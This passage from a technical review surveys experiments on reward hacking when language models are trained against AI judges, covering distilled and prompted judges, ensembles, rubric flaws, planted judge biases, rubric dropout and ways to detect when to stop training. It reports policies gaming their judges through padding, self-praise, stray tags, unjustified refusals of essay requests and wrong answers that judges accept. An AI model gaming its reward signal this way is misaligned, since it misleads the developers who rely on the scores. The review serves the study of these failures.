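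| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking, low gold score |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High gold score |
| 8B, reasoning imitated from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High gold score |

The 8B judge that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone agreed with gpt-oss-120b as often as the 4B judge that imitated it, but the gold scores of the policies trained with the two judges moved in opposite directions. The judge with the highest agreement of all led to reward hacking. Longer reasoning helped. The 8B judges trained on traces averaging 43 tokens led to worse hacking than those trained on traces averaging 200 tokens, and neither did as well as the judge trained on traces of about 980 tokens.

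A likely explanation is that a judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning also copies its errors. When the policy finds an answer that exploits the small judge, that answer usually exploits gpt-oss-120b too. Judges trained in other ways make more errors that gpt-oss-120b doesn't share, so it can spot answers that exploit them. If this is right, the high gold scores mostly reflect how closely the small judge copied the large one, and are little evidence of whether the policy improved.

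Liu and colleagues also used the original Qwen3-4B as a directly prompted judge, with reasoning but no training for the role. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b improved very little. The researchers conclude that the strong results came from training on the gold judge's output, not from Qwen3's ability to reason. That seems right, but it doesn't make the untrained judge the worse choice. No one asked people to compare the policies, but users would probably prefer a slightly improved Llama to one that refuses to write essays.

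### The opposite ranking in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that judges that answer immediately usually trained better policies than judges that reason first. The gold judge was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as the better one. It gives its verdict without reasoning and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

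The gold judge then relabelled about 21,800 other pairs, and Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from these labels. The answer-only judges learned to reproduce the verdict. The reasoning judges trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for matching the gold judge's verdict, regardless of their reasoning. On fixed pairs of stories, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size.

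The policies were trained with online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to answers the policy has just generated. At each step the policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the software dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. DPO does not protect against over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

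Raychev and colleagues converted the gold judge's comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91% of the time. The table gives the lead of the answer-only judge's policy over the reasoning judge's policy, each at its peak.

| Policy | Judge | Lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
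| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those seven the interval is entirely above zero. But each setting had only one training run per judge, and the intervals cover only uncertainty from the stored comparisons, so a second run could shift the ratings by more than the intervals account for.

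Even among reasoning judges, a less accurate judge can be better to train on. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its own training, and the version with 79.2% accuracy produced a stronger policy than a later version with 82.3%.

### Trained judges against off-the-shelf ones

Raychev and colleagues also trained a 4B policy using off-the-shelf 4B models as directly prompted judges. For answer-only judging, training the judge clearly helped. The policy peaked at 961 Elo with the trained judge and 476 with the untrained one, and it scored higher with the trained judge throughout.

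For reasoning judges, whether the trained or untrained judge produces the better policy depends on when training stops. The gold judge rated the trained judge's policy 803 at step 320 but only 501 at step 460. Over the same period, the policy's rating under its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, and this divergence is the usual sign of reward hacking. The untrained judge's policy had a gold rating of 542 at step 460. The final 41-point difference is small and comes from single runs, but the 302-point fall is hard to dismiss. A developer with no gold judge would have seen only the rising rating and had no reason to stop at step 320.

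Larger judges generally helped, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. In a separate set of ratings, which can't be compared with the figures above, a 4B policy peaked at a rating of 1,488 with a 4B answer-only judge and 1,719 with a 14B one. Against a 4B reasoning judge, an 8B policy peaked sooner (around step 130) than a 4B policy (around step 320). Gao and colleagues had found no such effect of size when they compared two policies.

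There are good reasons to doubt that the answer-only policies wrote better stories. The gold judge belongs to the same model family as the small judges and also answers without reasoning, so it may share more preferences with the answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the answer-only story only 42 times. In the setting with a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories the answer-only policy wrote at its peak had the same opening line. Human readers would probably tire of that quickly, but a judge that sees two stories at a time can't detect the repetition.

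### Whether the two experiments conflict

Reasoning judges did better in Liu and colleagues' experiment and worse in Raychev and colleagues', but differences in how the judges were trained explain much of the conflict. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and when Liu and colleagues did the same, those judges failed too. Both experiments therefore found that a judge can learn to reach the right verdicts on fixed answers through reasoning and still be a poor source of reward.

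Raychev and colleagues' gold judge writes no reasoning to imitate, so they couldn't have used the method that worked for Liu and colleagues. They did train a 4B judge on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, but it reached only 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for reinforcement learning. Because Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model and not the gold judge, this result doesn't test Liu and colleagues' method.

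The results for judges without reasoning are harder to reconcile. These judges led to severe hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiment but did fairly well in Raychev and colleagues', where the policies trained with them lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, against 130 for reasoning judges. One possible reason is the length of training. Raychev and colleagues' policies wrote about 177,000 stories in 460 steps, while Liu and colleagues' had written at least 700,000 answers by the time the gold scores of the reasoning-judge runs began to climb steeply. Longer runs in creative writing might also have ended in severe hacking. The experiments also differ in the task, the training algorithm and whether the judge scores answers or compares them.

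The gold judge may have favoured policies trained by the judges most like it, which would also explain both results. In each experiment, the winning judges reasoned before answering if the gold judge did, and answered immediately if it didn't. Researchers could test this explanation by having people and two gold judges, one that reasons and one that doesn't, grade the same policies. Until someone does, neither paper is good evidence for or against reasoning in a distilled reward model.

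### How much preference data limits optimisation

AI labels are cheap, so developers might hope to prevent over-optimisation by collecting many more of them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show why this brings slow returns. In their model, the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that may move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, and learns about rewards only from $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

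$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The argument for the data limit is short. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any others. The best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, so even perfect use of the data can't do better than picking the best relevant answer among those compared.

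The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. The policy can safely move further while $K$ is smaller than the data term, but beyond that point, moving further adds no real quality and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful value of $K$ by only about 0.69.

To test this, they used a 70B reward model as the gold judge and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers. These highest scores closely followed the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That quantity grows by only 40% when the data increases 500-fold. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A plain logarithm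 fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern held when they randomly flipped a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. Best-of-n sampling with 8,192 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8, whereas PPO runs can exceed 100 because reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same gain. Developers therefore can't use $\log M$ as a stopping point for PPO. The theory also assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the rewards. Comparisons between a trained policy's new answers break this assumption, since those answers are already better than random ones. This fits the large savings that Asghari and colleagues got from fresh answers.

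### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. An answer that exploits a flaw in one of them should get lower scores from the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a 7B gold judge and ensembles of five small models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

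They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two penalise answers on which the models disagree. If the five models score an answer 8, 7, 7, 6 and 2, the mean is 6 and the minimum is 2. The variance is 4.4, so subtracting half of it from the mean gives 3.8.

With best-of-n sampling, both of these methods prevented over-optimisation, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy. All three beat a single reward model, by up to about 75% with noisy labels. With PPO, the two cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also took a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's final performance. A KL penalty that has little effect on its own may therefore still be useful with an ensemble.

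Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with real human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, with different random seeds, and built reward models on each. When used to select the best of many summaries, an ensemble across all five pretrained models beat the baseline 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one pretrained model and 85.3% for a single reward model. Differences introduced early in training make an ensemble more useful, but pretraining several models is expensive.

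Even the more varied ensembles didn't stop the policies from exploiting shared errors. About 8% of the helpful replies in the preference data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's replies did. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the source. All five reward models scored these features too highly, so combining them changed little. Eisenstein and colleagues also found more reward hacking when they graded the policies with a prompted PaLM 2 than with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. This supports the suspicion that a gold judge related to the reward models misses the errors it shares with them.

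Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic behind this limit. If $J$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Five judges with unrelated errors cut the variance to 20% of the original. With a correlation of 0.5, they cut it only to 60%, and fifty such judges would still leave 51%. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. The scores would look the same if the answers really were that good, so low disagreement between judges doesn't prove safety.

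If one model labels all the training data, an ensemble of distilled reward models can average out mistakes that arise in distillation, but not the labelling model's systematic errors, which every member learns. Using labels from several unrelated models should help more than adding more reward models trained on the same labels, at least when the labelling models don't share the same weaknesses.

The same problem is worse in ensembles designed to use less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) avoids running several full models by putting several scoring layers on one shared language model and taking the lowest score. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that giving each member its own small set of adapter weights works better against reward hacking than changing only the final layer. In both designs, the members share one pretrained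 model, an arrangement that Eisenstein and colleagues found less effective.

### Retraining on fresh answers

Retraining the reward model tackles staleness directly. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers cover the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Each extra round adds less than the one before. The second adds an estimated $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. These estimates assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

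*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran the procedure with a gold judge and found a similar pattern. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and the problem never disappeared completely. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust option, though it left less room for optimisation.

New labels correct a reward model only where the labelling judge is right. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b gave the unjustified refusal a top score, so retraining the small judge on its new labels would have reinforced the error. Adding GPT-4.1 as a second labeller might not have helped, since it accepted the same kind of answer. Both models come from OpenAI, and the experiment didn't report whether a judge from another developer would have caught the problem. Liu and colleagues found it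 by reading the policy's answers, which takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on any judge.

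## Training experiments with directly prompted judges

A directly prompted judge does not go stale, but its errors also stay the same throughout training, and the policy writes thousands of answers that may trigger them. Mathematics is convenient for measuring the harm these errors do, because researchers can hide the correct answers from the judge and the policy during training, then use them to check how many of the accepted solutions are right.

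### Rising acceptance and flat accuracy

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models against a directly prompted judge on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 worked solutions. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. A frozen judge read each problem and solution, without the correct answer, and replied "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was right. The reward came from the probabilities of those two words. Training used GRPO with 64 answers per step and no KL penalty.

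Wang set a score threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, and counted an answer as accepted if its score passed that threshold. The table shows results on held-out problems before training and after 150 steps for the judges from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Policy | Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
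| 0.5B | 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, most of them with two to four random seeds. Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations for which he recorded it. Average held-out accuracy never rose by more than four points at any checkpoint, and it fell under the weaker judges. With OLMo 2 1B as the judge, the 0.5B policy ended up solving 2% of the problems, while the judge accepted almost everything the policy wrote.

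A control used the same recipe with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it could have improved with better rewards than the judges gave. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so its lack of improvement under the judges is weak evidence against them. Its collapse to 9% or 2% accuracy is stronger evidence, because its accuracy hardly changed with the answer key.

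With the 3B judge, the share of correct answers among those the 1.5B policy wrote during training rose from 51% to 74%. When Wang tested the checkpoint at step 50, accuracy with random sampling had risen by 23 points, but accuracy with greedy decoding had risen by only 3.5, which could be chance. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving the answer it already favoured, which is easy to mistake for learning when looking only at the training logs. The same thing happened early in training with the answer key, so it isn't a sign of reward hacking.

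Most of the accepted wrong answers look like ordinary schoolwork. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge, the strongest of the Qwen2.5 judges, gave this solution a score of 0.82.

Wang examined 220 wrong answers that the judge had accepted. The first error was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. These answers were no longer than the wrong answers the judge rejected, and a filter for empty text would catch none of them. The judges also had to answer in one word, without any working. A judge allowed to reason, or made to commit to its own answer before reading the policy's, might well have caught the 31, but Wang did not test either.

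### Judge quality and the gap to the policy

Better judges held up better. Wang measured the depth of the problem with the false-positive rate, corrected for the wrong answers that a judge already accepted at the start:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

For the 0.5B policy and the 7B judge, the rate rose from 16% to 47%, so $h$ was 0.37. It was 0.82 with the 3B judge and 0.98 with the 1.5B judge. Larger judges also had lower $h$ within the Llama and OLMo 2 families. But size predicts $h$ poorly across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, $h$ was 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama 3.1 and 0.85 for OLMo 2.

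A judge's ability to separate right from wrong answers before training was a more useful guide. Wang measured this with the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across the 12 combinations, its rank correlation with $h$ was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Static testing worked better here than for Lee and colleagues' two reward models, whose accuracy figures were nearly useless as a guide. One likely reason is that Wang tested each judge on the policy's own answers. The judges also differed far more from each other, with AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89.

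It is less clear whether the gap between judge and policy matters separately. If it did, $h$ should take longer to pass 0.5 when the judge is further ahead of its policy. Wang compared two cases chosen in advance. With a 3B judge and a 0.5B policy, a 6.3-fold difference in parameters, $h$ passed 0.5 after about 26 steps. With a 7B judge and a 1.5B policy, a 4.9-fold difference, it took about 90. This is evidence that the judge's own quality matters rather than the gap. But a better judge is usually also further ahead of the policy, and 12 combinations were too few to separate the two effects statistically.

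The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy. Wang included one judge with fewer parameters, Qwen3-0.6B, and saw no sign that the size gap made results worse. But that judge could solve 58.5% of the problems itself, compared with 61% for the policy, so it was hardly weaker.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a larger difference between policy and judge at Google DeepMind. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out mathematics problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward continued to rise. When the answer key provided the reward instead, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

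Weakening the judge further made the hacking start sooner. This doesn't settle Wang's question either, because a weaker judge is both worse in absolute terms and further behind the policy. To separate these effects, researchers would need to train policies of widely varying strength against the same judge, including some much stronger than the judge.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't require a better judge. They trained the policy to act as a critic as well, arguing against each solution before the judge decides. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the answer key, and accuracy stayed high for much longer. The critic needed a 150-word limit. In early runs without one, it also began hacking the judge by writing longer critiques, which won on almost every prompt because the judge favoured long text.

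### Misread criteria and missing criteria

Rubrics give the judge smaller, more specific questions, but the reward can still be wrong in two ways. The judge may misread a criterion, for example by crediting a summary of the kitten post with "mentions the disclaimer" when the summary says only that the agency won't pay. The rubric may also leave out something important. The kitten rubric has no criterion for length, so even with a perfect judge, a policy that copied the whole post word for word would meet all four criteria and earn the full reward of 1.

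In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B), and checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the model's answers before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, while the weak judge agreed on 83% for medicine and 76% for science.

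The measure of misreading was the share, weighted by importance, of criteria the training judge had just begun to credit that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

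The misreadings were of three kinds, which were similarly common. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions. Using a stronger judge therefore reduces all three kinds of error by a similar factor. Splitting compound criteria into single claims might help with any judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

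The missing criteria undermined the results more. The panel's three models compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when not given it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

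The rubrics largely rewarded this. Criteria for including something in an answer carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the answer to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts that an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or padded. Physicians who write rubrics face the same difficulty, and inclusion criteria still carry 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench.

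The verdict without a rubric also came from AI judges, and no human checked it. But AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the verdict is more credible because these three turned against answers that had grown much longer. The link to inclusion criteria is only a correlation, and each setting had a single training run. The obvious test would be to change the balance of the rubric and train again. Even here, a stronger judge helped somewhat, roughly halving the loss of overall quality on medical questions and cutting it by about four fifths on scientific ones.

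Rubrics don't protect distilled judges either, as Liu and colleagues' 14B judge with rubrics showed.

### Which biases a policy finds

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to see which of them a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. The reward for each answer was

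$$J_{\text{biased}} = J + \alpha\, b$$

where $J$ is an ordinary rubric score from Qwen3.5-27B, $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of them on instruction following and on medical questions. The policy came to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478.

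Hacking began sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. In instruction following, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful early answers than in the rest, and hacking began at step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in the rest, and hacking began at step 478. The medical runs followed the same order. GRPO reinforces whatever a high-scoring answer contains, so a harmless habit that accompanies good answers spreads even before the policy learns to exploit the bonus.

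Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly, but it spread more slowly for the layout bias. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy might have exploited the layout bias faster.

The hacking also harmed the skills that training was meant to improve. Without a planted bias, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, training lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the same bonus reduced the score from 31.7 to 23.7, whereas training without a planted bias raised it to 33.3. A bonus of 0.5 is much cruder than most real biases, so losses from real biases may differ in size. The policy found the biases in the same order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

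This gives developers a reason to test judges for bias toward features common in the policy's good answers, such as length or confident phrasing, before looking for unusual tricks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which published tricks a policy will exploit with a given judge, also to help developers screen judges before training.

### Reference answers

Where a correct answer exists, giving it to the judge should prevent most errors like the one about Randy's pictures, since comparing 31 with 41 needs no arithmetic. But it isn't a complete defence, as the collapse with Qwen2.5-72B showed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found the same with a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which received the problem and the true answer and scored GSM8K solutions from 1 to 5. The policy still learned to raise its score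 by adding stray brackets and HTML tags, and its accuracy peaked early.

In that experiment, either a KL penalty or a penalty on large gradients prevented the worst of the hacking, and the gradient penalty led to better final accuracy. In contrast, Liu and colleagues found that no strength of KL penalty solved the problem for a distilled 14B judge. Bracket and tag tricks probably take a policy far from its normal writing, which a KL penalty discourages. A fluent solution with one wrong sum stays close to that writing, so the penalty would be a weaker defence against the errors Wang found.

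For open-ended questions, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes consistent gains from using rubrics written from reference answers instead of a judge that gives one overall score. But these rubrics carry the risk that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because a reference answer mainly shows what to include.

### Calibrated scores

Agnihotri and Kapoor got the best result without reference answers, using their calibrated 27B judge to train Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics. Accuracy on the MATH500 test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% in 100 steps, compared with 76.9% when training used the answer key. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the improvement. The model showed no sign of hacking the judge during the run.

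The judge's scores worked less well on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, where the judge was overconfident. A policy trained on the judge's scores for only these problems reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained with the answer key, although the difference could be due to chance.

Calibration is unlikely to explain the success by itself. Wang also adjusted his judges' scores to match the accuracy of the starting policies' answers, using the same kind of two-parameter formula, and the policies still exploited them. This adjustment stretches and shifts the scores but leaves their order unchanged, so a wrong answer that outscored a correct one still does. It can, however, limit the size of the updates. Agnihotri and Kapoor did not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the policy learned little from groups whose answers the judge scored similarly. Wang's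 setup did divide them, which removed that benefit.

Their judge was also about sixteen times the size of the policy, and they kept a small KL penalty. They had predicted that training on scores from the judge's trained output layer would produce a better policy than training on the same model's next-token probabilities, but they considered the broader hypothesis only partly supported. The judge's strength probably mattered more than the form of its scores.

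The choice of answers for calibration matters too. Wang's calibration answers came from the policies before training, when the most damaging errors may have been rare. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) instead uses envelope sampling to choose which answers experts label, looking for those on which a misjudgment would most harm the trained policy. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, adjusting the judge with a few of these labels reduced reward hacking, while using labels on the original model's answers did not.

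### Rubric dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that the scores stay comparable. If a policy has learned to satisfy "well organised" with the same bulleted summary every time, it gets no reward for that summary whenever the criterion is missing. Shan and Shao describe the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting to one fixed version, and dropout is a standard treatment for overfitting in neural networks.

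A small calculation shows the intended effect. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ the answer's verdict on it minus the group's average. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, the answer's lead over its group has the following mean and variance:

$$(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by a full verdict on a single criterion of weight 4, and another leads by as much on each of four criteria of weight 1. If half the criteria are missing on average, both answers have a mean lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The policy therefore gets a noisier signal from a trick that wins on one criterion than from an answer that is better on many. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation.

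Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, graded the policies on other benchmarks. The table gives the 8B policy's peak gold scores and their averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, later | Science, peak | Science, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
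| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slows the decline in scores after the peak. It raised later scores by 2 points on medicine and 7 on science, but even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropout would help much less if a developer could stop training at the peak. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, and a method that put more weight on the criteria that best separated the answers did worse still.

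Some rubrics contain overlapping criteria. If two such criteria are each dropped independently half the time, at least one remains in 75% of steps. Dropping similar criteria together reduces this to 50%, and it improved the gold scores further at every model size. Neither form of dropout requires extra judgments, because the judge grades the whole rubric in one call. But dropout can't add a missing criterion, and the gold judge also graded with rubrics, so the experiment would not have revealed the fault behind the 78.4%.

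### Ranking answers within a group

As *GRRM* (2026) points out, a judge that puts two answers to the same prompt in the wrong order pushes a policy trained with GRPO in the wrong direction, even if each score looks sensible on its own. The judge can instead compare the answers directly, with each answer's share of wins used as its reward. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes this method as one of its baselines. Eight answers make 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

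Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, tried this and a version that takes less computation, in which the judge compares each new answer with a few fixed reference responses from an earlier model. The baseline's reward was the judge's stated probability that an answer was better than a single alternative. For a Llama 3.1 8B policy, counting wins against the fixed responses raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8% to 39.4%. Taking a majority vote over eight judgments per comparison raised it to 41.3%. With voting, accuracy on MATH-500, which has an answer key, rose from 41.2% to 48.6%, so the gains don't depend only on an AI grader's preferences.

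The judges in these experiments were reward models trained on human preferences, so the result may not carry over to judges without that training. Ranking also discards how much better one answer is than another, so four answers with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins get the same advantages whether they differ greatly in quality or hardly at all. The reported gains are in final performance, not in resistance to reward hacking, and Liu and colleagues' pairwise judge did not prevent hacking.

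### Finding the point to stop

In several of these experiments the policy improved before it got worse, so a developer who noticed the turning point could keep the best checkpoint. The training reward is no help, since it usually goes on rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write answers, and compute how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

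$$\Delta = \text{average of}\;\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $C$ is the rubric, and the average is per token. The value is normally negative and moves toward zero as the policy learns to do without the rubric what it can do when given it. In all four runs, the value followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. It can be used to detect a judge that misreads the rubric, but not a gap in the rubric, because the answers used as the standard come from the same incomplete rubric.

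Wang, Hao and colleagues had an AI agent search the training logs instead, comparing early answers with late ones to find habits that had become more common. The agent had access to the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics but not the planted bonus. Its estimate of when the hacking began fell within the researchers' range in four of the six hacked runs and was five and six steps early in the other two. Monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Each run had only one planted bias, and a real judge's biases would be harder to separate.

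## Training experiments in which the model judges itself

When Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding, its main attraction was that a model's judging could improve along with its answers. The model's errors can also build up, and researchers have found both outcomes, sometimes in the same training run.

### Early gains in chat

Yuan and colleagues tested three successive models. The first had learned only from the human-written answers and the judging examples. The second had also gone through one round of training on the model's own judgments, and the third had gone through two.

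| Test | Checked against | First model | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, wins over GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4's verdicts | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judging, pairs ranked correctly | Human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K, word problems | Answer key | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | Answer key | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | Answer key | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

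The model's judging improved even though neither round added judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model got better at following instructions in general, including the instructions for judging. But the gain was only three points, whereas the original judging examples had raised accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7% before self-rewarding began. The test also used answers written by people, while the model judges its own answers during training.

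The evidence that answers improved comes mostly from GPT-4's judgments. In the only human check, the researchers judged answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one, and they also preferred the later models. Answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, which probably made both GPT-4 and the researchers rate the later models higher.

The model did not become more accurate on the tests with answer keys. Yuan and colleagues expected little change because the training prompts resembled ordinary chat requests. Small losses on such tests are common after preference training. A reader who saw only the AlpacaEval figures might assume that the model had also become more accurate.

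### Training the judging skill

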